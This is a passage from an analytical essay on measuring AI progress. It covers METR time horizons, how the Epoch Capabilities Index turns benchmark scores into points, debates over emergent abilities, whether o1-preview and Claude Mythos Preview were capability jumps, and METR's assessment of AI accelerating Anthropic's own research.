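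Lewis shows why it is odd to treat task length as capability itself. Claude Opus 4.6 has more than twice the task-length horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the field's earlier progress combined. He concedes that the example may be unfair, because the horizon of Opus 4.6 is so uncertain. But any quantity that grows exponentially gains more in its latest doubling than in its whole earlier history, so the same implausible conclusion would follow from each new doubling, every few months.

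His explanation is that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. A child who hasn't memorised the times tables takes somewhat longer over them than an adult does. But the adult might need weeks of study to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an afternoon, and few people would say that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. If Lewis is right, a horizon that doubles at regular intervals reflects a linear rise in ability. He admits that this is partly a matter of taste, since the same numbers fit either description.

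### How the ECI turns scores into points

The ECI tries to do better than single benchmarks, each of which covers only a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and so would many far better models. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. Ho and colleagues therefore combined many benchmarks, using this equation:

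score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses. The slope α_b determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, a model with an ability of 1 should score 27%, and one with an ability of 4 should score 88%. With a slope of 3, the same two models would score 5% and almost 100%.

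These abilities, difficulties and slopes all have to be estimated from the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. A computer adjusted all the unknowns together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, A and C can be compared through B. The calculation uses no release dates, so the steady rise of the best models over time comes from the scores themselves. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks.

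The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so both can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

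The shape of the curve matters more. With a logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95% on any benchmark with the same slope. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which makes the first gain about three times the second. The two fitted the data about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. The spacing between models therefore depends partly on an assumption that cannot be tested with these scores.

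Epoch nevertheless describes the scale as linear, so that in theory ten points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many users had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had dulled people's reactions, or that there was too little data on early models. Lewis thinks there was never any reason to expect the intervals to match people's impressions.

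The choice of curve has little effect on the broad picture. Lewis himself calls this objection relatively minor, because other reasonable curves would mostly move neighbouring models slightly closer together or further apart. The ECI also tracks time horizons fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In their conversion, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four and a half ECI points, close to the rule of thumb that Naam cites.

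### Smooth gains that look sudden

Researchers argued about a version of this problem before the ECI existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of the paper's examples, arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums right, but a version with 13 billion weights began to succeed. If abilities do appear this way, a new kind of ability could arrive without warning.

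Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness came from how answers were scored. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit scored zero, the same as gibberish. If an answer takes ten steps, each equally likely to be right, and a single mistake spoils it, steady improvement at each step can produce a sudden rise in the score.

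| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Scores rise gradually down the middle column when a marker gives credit for each step. If only perfect answers count, scores stay near zero until the model gets more than 80% of steps right, and then climb rapidly. A small test exaggerates this effect. With 100 questions, a model that gets half its steps right has a 91% chance of scoring zero and appearing to have no ability at all.

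Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct digits, its arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition models by scoring them more harshly. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make many small improvements look like emergence.

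Some later evidence went against the critics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain threshold, and then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. A later paper by Schaeffer and other colleagues, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that how predictable performance is depends on the metric. Multiple-choice scores were especially hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

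A sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score is poor evidence of a new kind of ability. Better evidence would be a partial-credit score that stays at chance level through several generations of models and then rises.

The all-or-nothing score can still be the right one, because someone booking a trip needs every step to be right. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where only the last fraction of a percent of accuracy makes the system usable, with scientific discovery, where even rare successes would be transformative. So the accuracy at which a model suddenly becomes useful depends on the job.

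### Counting a jump in years

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of AI researchers, measured jumps in years of progress, which avoids having to decide what one unit of capability is worth. It compared each record with the trend before it and calculated how many years the excess would have taken at the old rate. If a measure had been rising by 3 points a year and one invention put it 9 points above the trend, the jump would be three years. AI Impacts looked mainly for jumps of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large.

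AI Impacts found ten events in roughly forty technological trends that were clearly large by this standard. They include the Great Eastern, the first transatlantic telegraph, the atomic bomb and a material discovered in 1987 that conducts electricity without resistance at far higher temperatures than earlier ones. Large jumps do happen, but the list doesn't show how often, since AI Impacts picked many of the trends because it suspected they contained one.

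Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress makes the choice of zero and unit irrelevant, since stretching the scale stretches the jump and the earlier trend alike. But the result still depends on which measure is used and what shape the old trend is assumed to have. The atomic bomb was worth thousands of years of earlier progress in explosive energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Similarly, someone who drew a straight line through AI models' time horizons in minutes would see a jump in nearly every record-setting model.

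### o1-preview

The most promising candidate for a leap among released models is o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from September 2024. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, with data from 1 September 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 126.19 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 130.00, a rise of 3.8 points in 464 days, or 3.0 points a year. After another 84 days, o1-preview scored 135.77, a further rise of 5.8 points. At the earlier rate, 84 days would have added 0.7 points. The remaining 5.1 points are a jump of about 1.7 years at that rate.

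An earlier version of Epoch's scores would give a slightly faster old trend, about 3.3 points a year, and a jump of about 1.6 years, but other reasonable choices change the result far more.

| Choice | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the old trend | 1.7 years |
| Same trend, low end of o1-preview's 90% interval | 0.5 years |
| Same trend, high end of that interval | 2.9 years |
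| Same trend, o1-mini in place of o1-preview | 2.0 years |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the old trend | 0.3 years |
| Epoch's line through all ten record-setting models without reasoning | 0.5 years |

OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview. Epoch counts o1-mini as the record-holder because it scored slightly higher, despite being smaller. Claude 3 Opus makes such a difference because it came out a year after GPT-4 and scored barely higher. Progress measured from there looks much faster, so o1-preview exceeds the trend by less. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with an interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were at the top of that range, there would have been no progress between GPT-4 and o1-preview, and the jump would equal infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate.

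A cruder check uses only the order of the scores. The Great Eastern held its record for about forty years, but models without reasoning matched o1-preview in less than five months, when Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.80 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 passed o1-mini later that month. Both models may have learned from data that reasoning models produced. If so, o1-preview's lead would have lasted longer without that data.

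In every version of the calculation that gives a usable answer, o1-preview falls far short of a ten-year jump. But a jump that large is close to impossible in a field that moves this fast. At the old rate, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 161 in September 2024, which no model in Epoch's table reached until April 2026. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, nearly four times the whole rise from GPT-4 to June 2026. AI Impacts' standard can rule out an event like the atomic bomb, but a model could skip two years of progress, with serious consequences, and still not meet it.

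The models that followed o1-preview don't seem to fit a pure jump, which would have given them all the same lead over the old trend. The next table compares several models with the line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with the line Epoch fitted to record-setting reasoning models.

| Model | Released | ECI | Lead over the old line | Position on the reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 1.7 years | 1.3 months behind |
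| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 3.7 years | 1.4 months ahead |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 5.5 years | level |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 6.9 years | level |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 8.9 years | about two weeks ahead |

The lead over the old line kept growing, as it would if progress had accelerated. No model in the table stands out from the newer line, partly because Epoch fitted that line to the same models. On this evidence, o1-preview looks more like an early point on a steeper trend than an isolated jump.

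### A faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 and that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. The later table gives 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for models without reasoning. Both analyses connect the speed-up with reasoning models.

The timing doesn't quite fit, because April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the change in time horizons even earlier, around February or March, and several models without reasoning were already on the faster trend line. In Epoch's table, the record among models without reasoning rose by 3.0 points a year up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by about 11 points a year from there to GPT-4.5. Either something besides reasoning sped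 up progress in these models too, or the way the index measures them changed.

Ho and colleagues tested how reliable such a finding is. When they simulated fields in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, their method detected the change within two or three months under realistic conditions. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the noisiest cases. In the real data, they estimated that growth after April 2024 was 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of their threshold of two. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, not as proof. Epoch AI has since used a different method, which compares how well each candidate curve predicts data that wasn't used to fit it, and the result makes the finding considerably stronger.

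Lewis raises a harder objection, which curve-fitting can't answer. Designers write benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. From 2024 they produced many on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the new models' greatest strengths. He calculates that these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. If the index doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will appear to speed up once the newer tests dominate.

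METR's time horizons might have the same flaw. The original suite combined very short software tasks with longer ones, and Lewis finds that the trend bends around when models finish the short tasks and start to make progress on the long ones. A long task is like the ten-step answer, since small gains on each step produce large gains on the whole task. If so, the ECI and the time horizon agree about 2024 because both began to include reasoning models' results on reasoning tests at about the same time.

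Lewis rightly calls his evidence "far from conclusive", because the index gives each benchmark its own slope to allow for sharper tests, and it may have done so correctly. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the overall rate of progress hardly changed, but that doesn't address Lewis's objection, because every random selection still runs from older tests to newer ones. They also checked whether companies had inflated their scores on the benchmarks they advertise. Models did slightly better on those, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference could easily have been chance.

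A leap would be easier to measure with a single test that stayed the same throughout. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, comes closest to this, and Epoch found no speed-up on it. That fits Lewis's account, though WeirdML's early record is short.

Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure, because a dollar of revenue means the same whatever happens to the benchmarks. But companies' combined revenue can grow faster each year even if each company's growth rate stays constant. Todd's figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* seem to support an acceleration. Leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd also notes, however, that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company sells $4 billion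 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another sells $1 billion and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second.

Progress probably did accelerate in 2024, because the acceleration appears on several measures and by more than one method. Its size is much less certain. Estimates for the ECI range from just under twofold to more than twofold, and the true figure is lower if Lewis is even partly right.

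### Claude Mythos Preview

A second candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It scored far above the company's earlier models on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Anthropic put it 5.8 points above the trend line through its previous record-setters, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. By AI Impacts' method, that is a jump of about five months. Todd puts it at about six months of progress in two months.

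Anthropic also estimated how much faster its progress had become, and the result depended heavily on where it placed the turning point. The speed-up was 1.9-fold if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. The 4.3-fold estimate is based on a single new model and two months of progress, and any jump gives a high rate when divided by a short enough period.

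Mythos Preview looked much less remarkable on the public index. Epoch had not scored it, but outsiders converted its AECI score into an ECI of about 161. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was at 159.5 on the day of the announcement, with a 90% range of roughly 157 to 164 for the next record. That puts the model about 1.3 months ahead of the trend, well within the normal scatter. Todd adds that 161 is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic made a mistake in scaling its index.

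Todd at first wondered which of the two indexes to trust, and suggested that Anthropic's probably contains more coding and agent tasks. According to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and has too few links to the public data for a direct comparison. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that the public estimate is only Anthropic's own data on another scale, so the two indexes' results cannot be independent.

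Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of trend. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with earlier Anthropic models, and the outsiders compared it with the best model from any company. In Epoch's table, Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.7 months behind the trend line for record-setting models at release, Opus 4.6 was 1.8 months behind, and Mythos Preview was 1.3 months ahead. The gain of about three months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is over half of the jump on Anthropic's index. Mythos Preview was a jump for Anthropic, but relative to the whole field it was mostly Anthropic catching up. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released 16 days after the announcement, scored 161.7, level with the estimate for Mythos Preview or slightly above it.

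Todd thinks the two most plausible explanations for Anthropic's gain are that it was a fluke or a catch-up, or that Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can get ahead of its trend with one fivefold increase, but it soon couldn't afford to repeat that every few months. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the old AECI line. That supports the idea that Mythos Preview's size explains the gain, though Anthropic must have trained Opus 4.7 too early for Mythos Preview to have helped much.

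In the spring Todd proposed testing whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro was about six weeks ahead of Epoch's line, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, was about two weeks ahead. Both leads are within the usual scatter, so as of June the public index showed no sign that Mythos Preview had started a faster trend for the field. Anthropic's own pace is a separate question. The website Globaia notes that the benchmark trend in METR's November study of Anthropic uses the AECI and includes newer models that the company hasn't released.

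## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic builds each new Claude partly with the help of earlier ones, so a better model may bring the next one sooner. This feedback loop is the main reason to expect rapid growth to continue after money and chips run short. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each discovery makes the next one harder. Growth becomes explosive only if the added effort more than makes up for this difficulty.

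### The condition for explosive growth

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from each unit of computation, and let R be its research effort. Economists often describe the growth rate of something like S with a formula of this kind:

g = k · R^a / S^d

Here k is a constant, and the exponent a sets how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the effort only doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same computers. The exponent d sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

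Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research. R then rises in proportion to S, and the formula becomes:

g = k · S^(a − d)

If a is greater than d, every improvement raises the growth rate and growth is hyperbolic. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If a is smaller, progress slows unless people or chips are added from outside. Hyperbolic growth therefore requires each gain to speed up research by more than the loss of easy discoveries slows it down.

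When a is 0.5, each doubling of S multiplies the pace by about 1.41. If each doubling also makes further gains 20% harder to find, the pace rises by a factor of 1.41/1.2, or 1.18, and each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in less than seven years, so some physical limit would have to intervene. If each doubling makes further gains 60% harder instead, each one takes 13% longer than the last, and the tenth takes three years. Doubling time stays constant when gains become 41% harder, and researchers would need good measurements to know whether they were above or below that figure.

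A faster pace doesn't by itself show that a is greater than d. A tool that made researchers three times as productive and then never improved would speed up progress at first. But researchers would also reach the hard problems sooner, and the pace would gradually fall back to what growth in staff and chips can support. The company would stay ahead of where it would have been without the tool, but its progress wouldn't keep accelerating. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed this question in a July 2026 note for METR introducing a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

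### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's researchers studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. According to the extracts Zvi quotes, Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AP notes that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

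The main finding is that Anthropic's scores on the AECI, its internal capability index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers also judge more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval doesn't account for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

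*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When the researchers included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the case for a doubling depends partly on the evidence that METR saw but could not publish.

The estimate has risen as newer models entered the data. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. Three of those finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The pace may still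 be increasing, as it would if a feedback loop were strengthening. But the three estimates share most of their data, and two or three strong models at the end of a series can raise a fitted slope substantially. METR's interval also extends down to 1.5, so the apparent rise may not be real.

The comparison also depends on the earlier rate. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison. If a normal rate for that period was 20% higher than the recorded one, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The index may also exaggerate the speed-up because it mostly covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In AP's account, METR says the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. But METR has also seen signs that some growth rates rose further recently, and that the AECI has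 at times understated growth in real-world effects.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so on this simple accounting AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project uses the same figure in its forecasts.

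The size of the acceleration doesn't establish its cause. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in the public index in 2024 was also about 1.9-fold, at a time when AI was doing little AI research. Epoch AI notes that companies changed several things within a few months, including how much they used reinforcement learning and how much computation models spent on each answer. The field could therefore nearly double its pace again without a feedback loop. But METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so most of it already reflects the faster trend. Anthropic's latest acceleration comes on top of the earlier one and needs a separate explanation.

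Outsiders can't judge METR's explanation, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public and used it heavily. The full report is about 100 pages long, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Cotra notes that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

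Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other companies go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, repeated this on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says many of its conclusions match his own. He also says AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promises that the company will publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a commercial reason to appear to be moving fast, but it also had a reason not to, because its safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration.

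Under that policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to automated research. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Her reading is defensible but not certain, because 1.9 is slightly below two and the policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier period, not the average one. Whether she is right also depends largely on how "expects" is interpreted.

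METR has become more inclined to think that Anthropic is close to such limits. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that automated research posed little risk. It found that the case did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

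### Cotra's arithmetic

Cotra argues that a company making progress twice as fast must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on things other than their work. She estimates that speedup at about tenfold and compares it to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is a larger gain than giving each researcher the output of a ten-person team, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

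Cotra's calculation uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Because the two are multiplied, their exponential growth rates add. If the total growth rate doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software must supply the whole increase. If each previously supplied half of the growth, software's contribution rises from half the original total rate to one and a half times that rate, so software must improve three times as fast. If software previously supplied two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Genewein and colleagues collected growth rates of fourfold a year for training compute and three- to sixfold for algorithms, which would give a factor of 2.8 to 3.3.

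This step assumes that a point on the AECI still represents as much effective compute as it used to. If Anthropic's recent training concentrated on the kinds of tasks in the index, the index could rise twice as fast with a much smaller improvement in software.

Cotra then turns from software to the people who write it. They need computers to test their ideas, and she assumes that labour L and experiment compute E matter equally:

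software growth ∝ L^0.5 · E^0.5

If E stays on its old trend, doubling software growth requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times, because the labour required rises with the square of the increase in growth. This is how she converts a factor of 2 to 3 in software growth into a factor of 4 to 9 in research labour.

The answer depends heavily on the equal weights and on the assumption about experiment compute. METR's published finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute, and a company with rapidly growing revenue might well have given its researchers many more computers for experiments. It might also have hired faster, in which case some of the extra labour is human. In the next table, each row after the first changes one assumption and keeps the others. None of the rows allows for ideas getting harder to find.

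| Assumption | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace doubles, software supplied half of growth, labour and experiments count equally | 3 | 9 |
| Software supplied two-thirds of growth | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Overall pace rises 1.3 times | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Overall pace rises 3 times | 5 | 25 |
| Only AI's 80% share of a 1.9-fold speed-up counts | 2.4 | 6 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7, experiments 0.3 | 3 | 4.8 |
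| Labour has a weight of 0.3, experiments 0.7 | 3 | 39 |
| Experiment compute is twice its old trend | 3 | 4.5 |

If labour can't substitute for experiments at all, no amount of extra labour could have caused the acceleration, because researchers with a hundred times as many ideas would still have to wait for the same computers. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore some evidence against such a strict bottleneck, provided that experiment compute did not surge.

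Cotra's last step raises her estimate from between 4 and 9 to about 10. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computers made up for ideas getting harder to find, so progress stayed steady. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, but hiring continues at its old rate, so AI has to make up the difference.

How much this adds depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which nobody knows well. After six months with software improving two to three times as fast as before, researchers are six to twelve months ahead of schedule. If holding the old pace required 20% more combined input (labour and experiments together) each year, the labour speed-up they need would rise from 4–9 times to about 5–13 times. If the input had to double each year, the speed-up needed would rise to 8–36 times. If ideas do not get harder to find, it would stay at 4–9 times.

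Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and these calculations suggest she is right. But the labour speed-up is larger than the overall one in every row of the table, so it is safer to conclude that if AI caused most of the acceleration, Anthropic's researchers are working much more than twice as fast.

Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year, which she calls naive, holds only if the acceleration compounds. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, the next year brings two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again after six months, the year brings three. If it doubles every three months, the year brings seven and a half, and the following year would bring 120. The November report measures only one change of pace, from before October 2025 to after it, which isn't enough to tell which of these patterns Anthropic is following.

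Cotra acknowledges that diminishing returns work against compounding, because AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the same pace. Once software is improving at twice its old rate, keeping up that rate for another year would require a further 1.4-fold increase in labour speed if the combined input had to grow 20% a year, and a fourfold increase if it had to double. Anthropic's progress could therefore speed up and then hold steady at the faster pace, even with a working feedback loop. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its current one.

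### The companies' own measures

Cotra takes some support from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, close to her own figure of ten. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity is different from a company's. In its May review, METR had similar complaints about an Anthropic survey, including its small sample and the way the questions were framed.

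Experiments give much smaller numbers. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to do some tasks with AI and others without, and the tasks with AI took 19% longer. METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, which makes them 1.2 times as fast, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. The true gain could be much higher, since the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. The tools were also much weaker than what Anthropic's staff use now. So these results don't disprove a twelvefold gain, but METR's earlier work found that people's estimates of their own gains can be quite unreliable.

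Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". More lines can mean more careless code, and writing code is only part of research.

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa concludes from the eightfold rise that researchers plausibly work more than twice as fast overall, though he notes that others at METR disagree and that nobody else checked the mathematics. The reasoning depends on how far coding can replace other work. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of thinking. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase means either that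 extra code makes up for some of the thinking, or that much of the extra code is of little use.

If coding and other work instead contribute equally, as Cotra assumes labour and experiments do, eight times the code means about 2.8 times the research output (the square root of eight). By Cotra's arithmetic, labour that is 2.8 times as fast makes software improve 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is the bottom of METR's range, though it describes the spring, before Anthropic had its latest internal models. Researchers' output would have had to triple again in a few months for the same method to give a doubling by October, even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The figure in the staff polls only doubled over a similar period.

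A third type of measure is the share of research that AI carries out. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausibly following by the end of that year. However, the share of work AI does doesn't directly show how much faster research becomes. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research is at most ten times as fast. Near-full automation would have far larger effects, but it would require AI to do the parts of research at which it is now worst. OpenAI has published a target date of March 2028 for an automated researcher, but this is a plan and doesn't measure how much research AI does now.

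### What kind of leap, and whose

METR's evidence bears on acceleration, but it doesn't show a jump by any single model or a new kind of ability. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. McCandlish reads the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. An AI that could choose the research questions and carry out the work by itself would be a stronger candidate for a new kind of ability. It would also make the formula's assumption that AI does all the research much more realistic. At present, people are still involved in the research, and their number limits how fast it can proceed.

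One company's index is weak evidence that the whole field is accelerating. Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the field, by about five months on the public index between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. A company that gains five months on the field within a year makes 17 months of progress in 12, which is 1.4 times the field's pace. If Anthropic had previously kept pace with the field, catching up would account for most of the increase from 1 to 1.9, leaving a speed-up of about 1.3. That is close to the 1.4 that METR found when it included other companies' models.

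AI may have helped Anthropic catch up with its rivals, but a company that is behind can also do so by copying ideas its rivals have already tested. A leading company has to find its own ideas, so the unreleased models matter most, because Anthropic trained them after it had caught up. The estimate of 1.4 may also be too low for the field as a whole, because other companies presumably have unreleased models too, and METR had access only to Anthropic's.

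Todd raised the same issue about revenue in the spring, when he asked whether Anthropic could keep up its faster growth once it made up most of the industry's revenue. If it could, the industry as a whole would grow at Anthropic's rate. Similarly, if Anthropic keeps up its research pace while leading, it will raise the record for the whole field, even if no other company speeds up.

The public index would take time to show this. If Anthropic advanced at 1.9 times the field's rate for four months, it would be 3.6 months ahead of the trend, or about four ECI points at 14 points a year. Epoch's 90% range for the next record model extends four to five points above its trend line, so the first of the unreleased models could match METR's figure exactly and still look like ordinary variation. After a year at that pace, the lead would be nearly eleven months, which would be easy to see.

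## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

METR measured Anthropic's doubled pace on well-specified tasks, which make up only part of most jobs. Sceptics give two reasons why gains on such tasks may not carry over to real work. First, an AI that can do a day's work is of little use if it fails half the time. Second, real jobs have unclear goals, depend on other people and produce results that no computer can check.

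### Succeeding half the time

Marcus objected in May that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". He noted that models still had plenty of room to improve at 80% success on METR's tasks, and even more at 95%. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a fourteenfold gap compared with the usual four- to sixfold one. But METR had few tasks long enough to estimate the 50% figure precisely, which may partly explain the gap. The 80% horizon is probably more trustworthy for the newest models. It has also risen, reaching 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview by Naam's figures.

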